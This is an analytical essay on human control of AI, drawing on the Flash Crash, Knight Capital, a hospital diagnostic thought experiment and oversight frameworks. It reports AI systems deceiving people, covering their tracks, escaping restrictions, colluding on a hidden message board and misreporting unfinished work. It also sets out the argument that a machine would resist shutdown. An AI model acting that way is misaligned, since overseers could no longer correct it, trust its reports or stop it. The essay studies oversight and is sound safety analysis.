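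Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car also separates skill from control. A passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control, the car does not wait for a command and stops at a gym, because the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy says the AI is in control only in this last case. But that car need not drive better than the others. The difference is who picks the destination, and Russell points out that making a self-driving car drive better will not make it start refusing the addresses it is given.

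Yampolskiy expects human control to fall as machines become more capable, and illustrates this with two curves that aren't based on measurements. He also offers a proof that explicit control must fail. If someone orders a machine to disobey, it breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This shows only that no person or machine can carry out a contradictory order. Chin and colleagues require only that a controller reach attainable goals, so failing to get a contradictory order carried out doesn't count as a lack of control.

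### Intelligence and access

The claim that the more intelligent party gets its way also leaves out what each party is able to do. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) expresses an agent's impact on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is the range of actions the agent is able and allowed to take, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Luuk calls C "control", though "access" fits better, since someone may be free to do many things without being able to direct any of them toward a goal. An agent with perfect intelligence, moderate knowledge and little access (I = 1, K = 0.5, C = 0.1) scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. A less intelligent agent with the same knowledge and wide access (I = 0.2, K = 0.5, C = 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.44, about seven times as much.

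The formula is circular, because C appears in every term. Luuk's simulation is more informative. In it, agents search a pool of hypotheses for useful discoveries. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is useful, its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. When one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds on 91% of its picks and one with β = 0.1 on 19%, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. The ratio rises as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9. When Luuk added steps that needed slow authorisation, the advantage in a digital setting dropped from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

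All of this assumes that a clever agent has to wait for authorisation like any other. Limited access does restrict what an intelligent machine can do, but a capable enough one might persuade people to give it more access or break through security to get it. Luuk accepts that purely digital settings offer weaker protection. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on a security test of Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

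### Delegation as a way of gaining control

People mostly adopt technology to get more control over something, and then worry that the technology will take control from them. The philosopher Di Nucci (2020) named this pattern in *The Control Paradox*. According to The Living Library, he also sees it in politics, where voters hand power to representatives to govern themselves better and then feel powerless.

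Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, explain why the fear of losing control to machines is often misplaced. They distinguish control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity. A practised walker has control of her steps without attending to them. A security guard who watches a bank's door all night while robbers tunnel in from below is controlling but does not have control. When a university department installs corridor lights that switch themselves on and off, its members give up the activity but may gain control, because the lights no longer stay on when somebody forgets them.

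Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that staff control the automatic lights in their department as long as they take part in a decision process that can reverse the choice to install them, such as the next department meeting. If administrators imposed the lights and staff have no say, the staff do not control them, however well the lights work. The requirement is stricter for military drones. A political leader who approved autonomous drones may be responsible for what they do, but does not control them without a shut-down button. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio leave the exact criteria open. Drones probably need a faster means of reversal because a bad drone could do a great deal of harm before the next meeting, while a bad lighting system would do little.

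The physicist Max Tegmark asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project answered that humans decide which tasks machines perform. He argues that machines have no values, because only living things do, and that they depend on people for energy, materials and code and have an off switch. Even when a weapon selects its own targets, he argues, people built it and wrote the target profile, so one should always look for the humans behind it.

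Despite their difference in tone, Mueller and Russell both think that people put the objectives into machines. Mueller concludes that people remain in charge, while Russell sees the danger in those objectives. But control also requires the ability to correct what happens after choosing a goal, and Mueller concedes that a drone can get "out of control" as a train can. His argument is a good guide to who is responsible, but much weaker evidence that anyone could still stop the machine. Russell replies to the off-switch argument that a superintelligent machine would foresee the switch's use and prevent it, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. That reply applies only to machines with both the foresight and the means to interfere, unlike a corridor light or a diagnostic program.

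### What keeps a more skilled agent in check

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The principal is often less skilled than the agent. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a principal picks an agent for specialised knowledge, and so can never check the agent's work completely. The arrangement is usually tolerable because the two share interests, the law punishes betrayal, the principal can find another agent, and at least some results are easy to check.

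Interests are the hardest of these to carry over to machines. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that paying managers in shares works by harnessing self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. Engineers could build self-interest into the agent, but that would create the conflict of interest that the payment was meant to resolve. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), principals who want to realign an AI agent's incentives must understand what "motivates" it, or assume that human incentives work on it. But a machine's designers choose its goals, which no employer can do with a surgeon. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, call this humanity's one key advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how well designers can state the goals and confirm that the machine has them.

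The law applies to the people around the machine. The standard American summary of agency law treats computer programs, "at present", as instruments of those who use them, so a patient harmed by a program's faulty diagnosis would sue a hospital or a manufacturer. The risk of a lawsuit gives the hospital a reason to be careful, as it would with any equipment, but gives the program none. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence, which no penalty on the agent could deter.

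A machine can be hard to replace when its buyer depends on the supplier and has lost the expertise to manage without it. Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 airliner that it weakened its own ability to see and fix problems, and the aircraft came nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. The computer scientist Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, recommends keeping enough expertise in-house to specify the work, judge it and change supplier. He warns that a firm using someone else's AI model also faces unannounced changes in the model's behaviour, price and availability.

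How easily a person can check a machine's results depends mostly on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, contrasts mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, which calls for a trusted agent or expensive supervision. A person can therefore be sure that a machine's proof is right even if they could never have found it themselves. The paper also recommends stricter limits on actions that cannot be undone, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

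Checks on an agent fail when the agent controls the evidence used to check it. At Barings Bank, the trader Nick Leeson effectively ran both the trading and the back office that processed his trades, and his managers were unsure who supervised him. He hid his losses until they destroyed the 230-year-old bank in 1995. He could do this without being cleverer than his superiors because nobody else kept the records that would have exposed him.

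A conscientious employee who receives an absurd instruction may hesitate or complain, but Spinellis thinks an AI agent often will not. Tomašev and colleagues worry that when a task passes from one agent to another and then to a third, each may carry out a slightly wrong request without question. Perfect obedience can therefore reduce the control of a person at the top who relied on subordinates to catch mistakes.

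### Can a machine be the controller?

Chin and colleagues call whatever sets goals an "entity", and whatever an entity uses to reach them a "system". An AI may count as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and they do not ask whether it is conscious. They apply the same rule to companies, which we say "want" profit without supposing that they feel anything.

Fourie describes a stricter view of agency, enactivism, which holds that an agent must mark its own boundary, live by norms that come from its own need to survive, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. Two enactivist philosophers conclude that current language models are not agents. Mueller similarly holds that only living things have values. Some theorists are more permissive and judge agency by behaviour alone. Fourie also separates moral from legal agency, and points out that the law already treats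 companies as agents without settling whether they have a conscience.

Much of this disagreement doesn't need to be settled to decide who is in control. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent whose user asks it to arrange a holiday abroad. It has to pick destinations, book flights and obtain a visa, so it sets many smaller goals that the user never thought of. In setting those goals it looks like one of Chin and colleagues' entities, but the user still sets the goal of having a holiday. Ride-hailing software already assigns jobs to human drivers, steers them on each trip and sets the measures by which the firm judges them, but the firm can rewrite the software. A machine can thus be a controller at one level and a tool at the level above, much as a middle manager directs staff and takes direction from superiors.

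The dispute over who is in control becomes serious when nobody oversees the machine. Even then, the machine need not be in control. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, a system that floods a court with fake evidence can stop the judges from doing their work without directing the court's decisions.

### A hospital and its diagnostic system

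Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a system that correctly diagnoses 80 out of 100 cases, while the department's doctors correctly diagnose 50. The system suggests tests and a diagnosis, and a doctor signs the treatment plan. Who is in control depends on who can change the goal, who would notice if the system departed from it, and who could withdraw the system without unacceptable losses.

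The hospital's medical board decides how the system weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary scan. The system may be better at identifying which patients are having heart attacks, but that does not determine how much a missed one matters. Patients should have a say in the goal too. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied to Di Nucci that systems such as IBM's Watson for Oncology bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions between doctors and patients. One such risk would be that the system ranks treatments by expected survival when the patient would rather have fewer months with less nausea.

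Noticing a deviation is harder. If the errors of doctor and system are independent, then when they disagree and one of them is right, the system is right four times out of five. Doctors who overrule it case by case will therefore do more harm than good. But for many diseases the correct diagnosis becomes clear later, through biopsies, operations and patients who come back. If auditors check 200 finished cases a month, they should find about 160 correct diagnoses, and chance will rarely move the count by more than about 11. If the system's accuracy slips from 80% to 65%, the expected count falls to 130, and auditors who could not have made the diagnoses themselves will see the drop within a month. A fault confined to a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 could last for years, because a month's sample has only an 18% chance of including even one such patient.

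Withdrawing the system would at first cause about 30 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. A hospital might accept that for a day while engineers look into a fault, but probably not for a year. The machine's advantage affects control here because a better system is harder to give up, even if no doctor has lost any skill. Doctors may lose skill as well. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) lists deskilling, over-trust in machines and shifts of power within hospitals among the dangers. If doctors who were out of practice got 35 diagnoses right per 100 instead of 50, withdrawing the system would cause 45 extra wrong diagnoses.

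Now change the facts one at a time, keeping each change as the next is added.

| What changes | Who can change the goal | Who would notice a deviation | Who could withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | The medical board | The auditors | The hospital, for a short time |
| The supplier takes over the weightings and updates them remotely | The supplier | The auditors | The hospital, for a short time |
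| Doctors copy the system's answer into the record as the final diagnosis, and auditors check against the record | The supplier | Nobody in the hospital | The hospital, if it saw a reason to |
| The hospital dismisses most of its diagnosticians | The supplier | Nobody in the hospital | Nobody, at a bearable cost |

The system is right 80 times out of 100 in every row, so its accuracy cannot explain the loss of control. When the supplier takes over the weightings, the hospital becomes a customer, but it can still see what it is getting and leave. It loses control when the record starts to come from the system, because the audit then compares the system with itself and finds almost perfect agreement. Leeson's arrangement was the same, except that here nobody intended it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes "passive" loss of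 control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or strong trust in the machine. The hospital fits that description. The supplier has not necessarily gained the control the hospital lost, since it may not know how the patients fare either.

Dependence alone would not have put the machine in control. A hospital cannot do without electricity, yet it decides how to use it and notices at once when the power fails. The harm from withdrawing the machine also depends on the best alternative, which need not be a human doctor. If a rival system gets 78 of 100 diagnoses right, switching to it adds two errors per 100 patients instead of 30 or 45. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) predicts that people will increasingly govern the conditions for decisions rather than each decision, which can work as long as they can still correct, restrict and replace the machines.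 This hospital would benefit more from keeping a second supplier and an independent record than from training its doctors to beat the machine.

A machine's superior ability therefore makes its deviations harder to notice and its withdrawal a greater loss, but it does not determine who sets the goal. The argument from intelligence is much stronger when a machine can act on the safeguards, as Mythos 5 tried to do with the maintainer. An agent with access to the hospital's records and staff email might edit the audit or mislead the board if its objective gave it a reason, whereas a diagnostic program that only returns an answer cannot. The hospital can deny the agent that access, and this precaution will work however good the agent is at diagnosis, provided it cannot persuade anyone to grant the access.

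## Can people control a process that runs faster than they can think?

The hospital's auditors could afford to take a month to notice that the diagnostic system had become less accurate. The owner of a faulty trading program may have only minutes before its losses ruin the firm. How much a process does between going wrong and stopping depends on its speed and on how long people take to respond:

N = r × (n + d + a)

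N is the number of actions the process takes in that interval, and r is its rate. People need time n to notice the fault, d to decide what to do and a to act.

A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres per second. If the driver takes 0.7 seconds to see brake lights ahead, 0.3 to decide and 0.5 to reach the pedal, the car travels 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres before it begins to slow. The table also includes two invented cases: a program that makes 1,500 trades a second, and a group of 100 AI agents that each take one step, such as running a command, every five seconds.

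| Process | Rate | Notice | Decide | Act | Done before anyone stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 metres/second | 0.7 s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 45 metres |
| Trading program | 1,500 trades/second | 60 s | 120 s | 30 s | 315,000 trades |
| 100 AI agents | 20 steps/second | 10 min | 5 min | 1 min | 19,200 steps |

The driver can allow for the 45 metres by staying 60 metres behind the next car. The trading firm's staff respond within three and a half minutes, which is fast for an office, but by then the program has made 315,000 trades.

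The formula assumes that the process runs at a steady rate and stops as soon as someone acts, but neither is always true. The car travels roughly another 60 metres after the driver brakes, and a process run by agents that can start more agents speeds up as it goes. A process whose rate doubles every ten minutes does about 15 times as much in an hour as one that keeps its starting speed.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

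In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous about European debt when a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

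| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had bought some of the contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
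| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In over 300 shares and funds, more than 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |

The selling rule made things worse because the program sold faster as volume rose, and the high-frequency firms raised the volume by rapidly reselling contracts. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

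Anyone trying to understand the fall before stopping it had about four and a half minutes. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and it was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this kind of deception.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code in the preceding days on seven of the eight servers that routed its customers' orders, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on.

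Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had already bought or sold enough. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $170,000 a second, and responding within the time in the table would have limited it to about $36 million.

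Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for such an emergency, and its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault as the eighth. Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what was wrong and what to do.

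### How slow people govern fast processes

Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to any automatic control. The account's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have tripped within about a second, whatever the cause of the fault, and could have stopped the losses. Setting a limit in advance lets people make the decision before the emergency, and having a machine enforce it shortens the time needed to notice and act.

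Exchanges apply the same idea to whole markets. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that people write the rules for trading halts while they are calm. In the American stock market, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The five-second stop in 2010 was too short for people to work out what was happening, but long enough for selling pressure to ease and for buyers, many of them automated, to return.

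Halts can also do harm. During the Flash Crash, many firms' programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares sold for a penny. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day the market closed less than half an hour after opening, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the limit, and the regulator suspended the scheme. The thresholds were too close together. A halt is also the same response to every kind of trouble, so by Ashby's law of requisite variety it can do little to steer what happens next.

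Making actions reversible reduces the damage even if people respond no faster. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades that were more than 60% away from the earlier prices. Most of Knight's trades stood, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled them in only six stocks. A system can also hold its actions before they take effect. If the hold lasts h seconds, only r × (n + d + a − h) actions take effect before someone intervenes, or none if the hold is longer than the response. A 15-minute hold on the 100 agents would reduce 19,200 steps to 1,200. Every legitimate step would also wait 15 minutes, which might be acceptable for outgoing email but not for a car.

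When a process runs too fast for people to correct, a machine has to correct it under a rule that people chose. Automatic emergency braking is an example. If it responds in 0.2 seconds, the car from the table travels 6 metres instead of 45 before the brakes engage. Engineers decided what counts as an imminent collision, and the driver decided to leave the system on, so people still set the goal.

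### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In July 2026, AI agents in internal security tests at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had cooperated for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Four months after the break-in, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

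*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which every research job has an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring program can stop the job by withdrawing that permission, so the safeguard does not rely on the job to shut itself down. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If the central system fails, the software refuses every request.

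The 35 seconds cover only the last term of the formula. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets for the other two. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The whole response can therefore take an hour and 35 seconds, or 3,635 seconds. At a combined 20 steps a second, the 100 agents would take 72,700 steps, only 700 of them in the last 35 seconds. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI is trying to do, would therefore prevent less than 1% of the steps.

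If a monitoring program ordered the halt itself and needed one minute to detect a problem and decide, the agents would take 1,900 steps, more than a third of them in the final 35 seconds. Fast halts are therefore most useful when a machine also detects the problem and decides to halt. Automating these steps makes mistaken halts more likely, though in research they mostly waste time.

An incident in September 2026 shows how much time can pass between an alert and a halt. A research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, long enough for the 100 agents to take 180,000 steps. Control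 Room would have made the halt itself quicker, but staff also needed a clear rule about when to stop a run and who may order it.

Noticing a problem can take even longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Knight's staff had received 97 emails about a fault, but nobody recognised it. The time to notice, n, ends only when somebody understands what a signal means, and a faster alert does not guarantee that understanding.

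CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the halt may also leave the underlying research process running, without further model output. A program that a model had already written and started might therefore continue until something else stopped it. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system under different conditions or said how often it has used the system, so the 35-second figure comes only from the company.

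### Oversight before the agent acts

AI agents are hard to oversee because they act quickly and because many small actions that each look reasonable can together cause harm. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever delegates a task should do much of the overseeing before the agent starts. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 an hour and she took a minute to check each, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour checking and might as well answer the messages herself.

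Baum and colleagues divide the work into a cycle. In the specification phase, the principal writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent then runs within those terms. Afterwards she inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts again. Humans can also intervene during the run.

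Suppose the agent declines one meeting with a student because the slot is taken, and another because the request came late. Each refusal is defensible, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because their requests tend to come at short notice and compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. The head of the group cares a great deal about supervising students but has never written this down. An alarm that checked one refusal at a time would not go off, whereas a weekly inspection could reveal the pattern and lead her to add a rule that protects supervision.

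The formula also applies to this slow process. If the agent wrongly turns away two students each working day and she inspects its work once a week, up to ten students go without a meeting before she can correct it. Inspecting more often would catch the pattern sooner, but a pattern takes time to form, so some delay is unavoidable.

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the cycle can fail. In a specification failure, the principal leaves out something important, as she did with supervision. In a translation failure, she writes the rule but the system cannot put it into a form the agent can use, perhaps because it has no way to represent exceptions. In a compliance failure, the agent has the rule but does not follow it. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In an inspection failure, the principal skips the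 review or does it carelessly, or the system produces too many records for anyone to read.

These failures can hide one another. A principal discovers what she forgot to specify by inspecting the agent's work, so if she stops inspecting, her omissions remain. An agent that misreports its work can also deceive a careful inspector, as Leeson did at Barings, unless she has records that the agent cannot alter. Baum and colleagues accept that current systems may not meet their requirements, and they think people should postpone using the agents if so.

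### The charge that the control is an illusion

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews could make a system look controlled when no one controls it. They reply that an agenda made of reasons differs from a compliance checklist, and that examining patterns of behaviour differs from filing records. They add that the principal must answer for harm whether or not she followed the procedures. In their view, this does not prevent the illusion of control but makes it possible to identify.

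The reply only partly succeeds. An agenda can be full of thoughtful reasons without being connected to the agent, just as Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to anything. Someone who read Knight's rules would have found the limit, but pushing a trial account over $2 million would have shown that it had no effect.

The secretary agent's owner could run a similar test by changing one rule, for example ranking students above journalists, and seeing whether the refusals shift. This applies Baum and colleagues' requirement that the agent's behaviour change when the agenda does, an idea they take from work on how systems track human reasons. She could also plant a few improper forwards among the week's records and see whether she finds them in her review. If the refusals do not shift or she misses the planted forwards, her control is at least partly an illusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues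 apply the same standard to companies. They call an untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact", and would also count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

The principal's duty to answer for harm is a weaker answer to the objection. It gives her a reason to inspect carefully, but she can have to explain something she had no way to correct. Her control depends on whether her revisions reach the agent and change what it does.

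Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, leaving out agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, and principals that are institutions. The events at OpenAI fall outside the account on two of these grounds, because they involved a company and a large group of cooperating agents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, after OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting, so a rule against that particular board would not have been enough.

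### Unforeseen events and permanent harm

Rules set in advance can handle some events that nobody foresaw. Nobody at Knight expected a function abandoned in 2003 to start trading again, but an enforced limit on the account would still have stopped it, because the limit applied to the size of the positions, whatever the cause. Limits on money, volume, access or speed work this way against any fault that shows up in the quantity they measure. They fail when the harm appears somewhere nobody thought to measure. In the case of the student meetings, a cap on total refusals would have done nothing if the total had stayed normal while students received most of them.

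Baum and colleagues suggest that agents should hand back control when they meet something new. This helps when the novelty is obvious, but an agent can't recognise an exception without some idea of what is normal. Each of the secretary agent's refusals looked ordinary, so a test for novelty would probably have missed them.

If harm is permanent and even one wrong action is unacceptable, N must stay below one, so the whole response must take less than 1/r seconds. For the 100 agents, this is a twentieth of a second, about half the fastest human reaction time, so a person could not stop them in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

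People can still control irreversible actions that are rare. If the agents delete a database or publish a document three times a day, a person can approve each one while the other steps run at full speed. The difficulty is recognising such actions in time. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people who each have a good reason to see it, until half a dozen have copies. The agent's owner could insist on approving every attachment, but that would not catch a reply that summarised the manuscript's findings.

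## Can people control what they do not understand?

People can evidently keep some processes in check without understanding them. An enforced limit would have stopped Knight Capital's faulty server even though nobody at the firm knew what was wrong with it. But control always seems to take some understanding, because a controller has to choose an action that leads to the wanted result, and so has to know, in some form, which actions lead to which results. A driver who did not know which way the car goes when the wheel turns left could stay on the road only by luck. The dispute is over how much of this knowledge a controller needs, and whether it has to amount to a model, a representation of the system that the controller can use to predict an action's effects.

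### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that good regulation requires a model of the system. In their setup a system varies, a regulator responds to it, and together they produce an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more equally likely.

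Suppose that cold, mild and hot mornings are equally common in an office. A regulator that heats on cold mornings, does nothing on mild ones and cools on hot ones might keep the office at 20°C every day, so the temperature would have an entropy of zero. If a coin toss determined whether it heated on each cold morning, the office would be at 20°C on five days in six on average and at, say, 14°C on the rest, and the entropy would be 0.65 bits.

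The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by using only the response whose outcome is already more common. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the variation is harmless but unnecessary. The best regulator without unnecessary variation therefore gives exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model, because its actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping". They concluded that model-making was no longer optional, and Chin and colleagues relied on their work when they required decision-makers to have a good model of their surroundings.

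Most people mean much more than this by a "model." In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Three switches, each turning on the right machine for one kind of weather, would satisfy the theorem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) adds that a regulator may count as a model even if it does the same thing in every state, as it could in an office so well insulated that it stays at 20°C. And because entropy measures only how consistent the outcome is, a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would count as a good regulator.

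Not every paper that cites the theorem takes these objections into account. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes the loose definitions, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which denies that the theorem has any implications for consciousness, fully accepts that regulation requires internal models.

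Wentworth also worked out when a regulator does need a real model. It must aim for the best possible decisions, receive its information in stages, and have reason to store as little as possible, and the later information must determine which of many problems it faces. A doctor who examines a patient in the morning and knows that the only decision in the afternoon will be whether to operate can just write down "operate" or "don't". If the afternoon could bring any of fifty decisions, the shortest note that covers them all is a list of what may be wrong with the patient and how likely each possibility is. A controller therefore needs a fuller model when it knows less about which decisions it will face.

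In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the claim that every regulator has a model by changing what "having a model" means. They proved that an observer can interpret any regulator, meaning anything that keeps a system within a chosen range, as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as it senses more. This covers both a detective who rules out suspects one by one and a doorstop, whose single unchanging "belief" is that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

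Conant and Ashby themselves described a kind of control that needs less knowledge, in which the regulator corrects errors after they appear. The regulator only has to detect that something has gone wrong and which way to correct it, whatever the cause. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the cow produce more heat when its blood cools. Conant and Ashby called this method primitive because it can never remove errors entirely, since the blood has to cool before the centre responds. The cow usually avoids this because nerves in its skin detect cold air and start the response early.

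### Learning to run a factory without being able to explain it

Psychologists have tested whether people can learn to control a system that they cannot describe. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used small computer simulations, the best known of which is a sugar factory. In each round a volunteer chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 and then sees how much sugar the factory makes. The volunteer does not see the rule behind it:

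P(now) = 2 × W − P(last round)

P is output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds. The program keeps output between 1,000 and 12,000 tons, and in about two rounds out of three it randomly raises or lowers the result by 1,000 tons.

The rule is short but hard to guess. Ignoring the random shifts, if the factory made 5,000 tons last time, 700 workers will raise output to 14 − 5 = 9 thousand tons. If the volunteer keeps 700 workers, output falls back to 14 − 9 = 5 thousand tons, then continues to alternate between 9 and 5 thousand. Keeping output at 9,000 tons takes 900 workers.

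Practice made Berry and Broadbent's volunteers better at running the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked through the task aloud. Many psychologists took this as evidence of two kinds of learning, one of which produces skill that people cannot put into words.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation of a related finding, that people who controlled the factory better gave worse answers to written questions about it. Someone who keeps the factory near its target sees only a few of its possible changes, while someone who controls it badly sees many. The questions covered the whole range, so good controllers were asked about situations they had never encountered.

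Buchner and colleagues then had 38 students at the University of Bonn run the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds, aiming for 9,000 tons. In the second block, students who had encountered a wider variety of changes hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The direct correlation between hits and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. It became −0.73 after the researchers used a statistical procedure to exclude ten students who had learned either very little or a great deal. But the procedure sorted students by the same two scores that were then correlated, so this figure probably overstates the link.

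A second experiment with 81 students only partly supported the explanation. Students whose target changed from block to block encountered an average of 39.5 different changes, compared with 31.1 for students with a constant target. According to the explanation, they should also have answered more of the 24 questions, but they answered fewer, 8.2 compared with 9.7. Evidently, people don't learn much from seeing more of a system if they have no time to make sense of it.

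The students' control was also modest. In the last 30 rounds of the first experiment, they came within 1,000 tons of the target about nine times. The rule implies that someone choosing workforces at random would do so about four times, and that someone who knew the rule could do so 25 times. The students had learned to influence the factory, but only a few could control it. Berry and Broadbent's volunteers did somewhat better, but their results and Buchner's both come from a system with one control and one output that responds at once.

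### Delays and side effects

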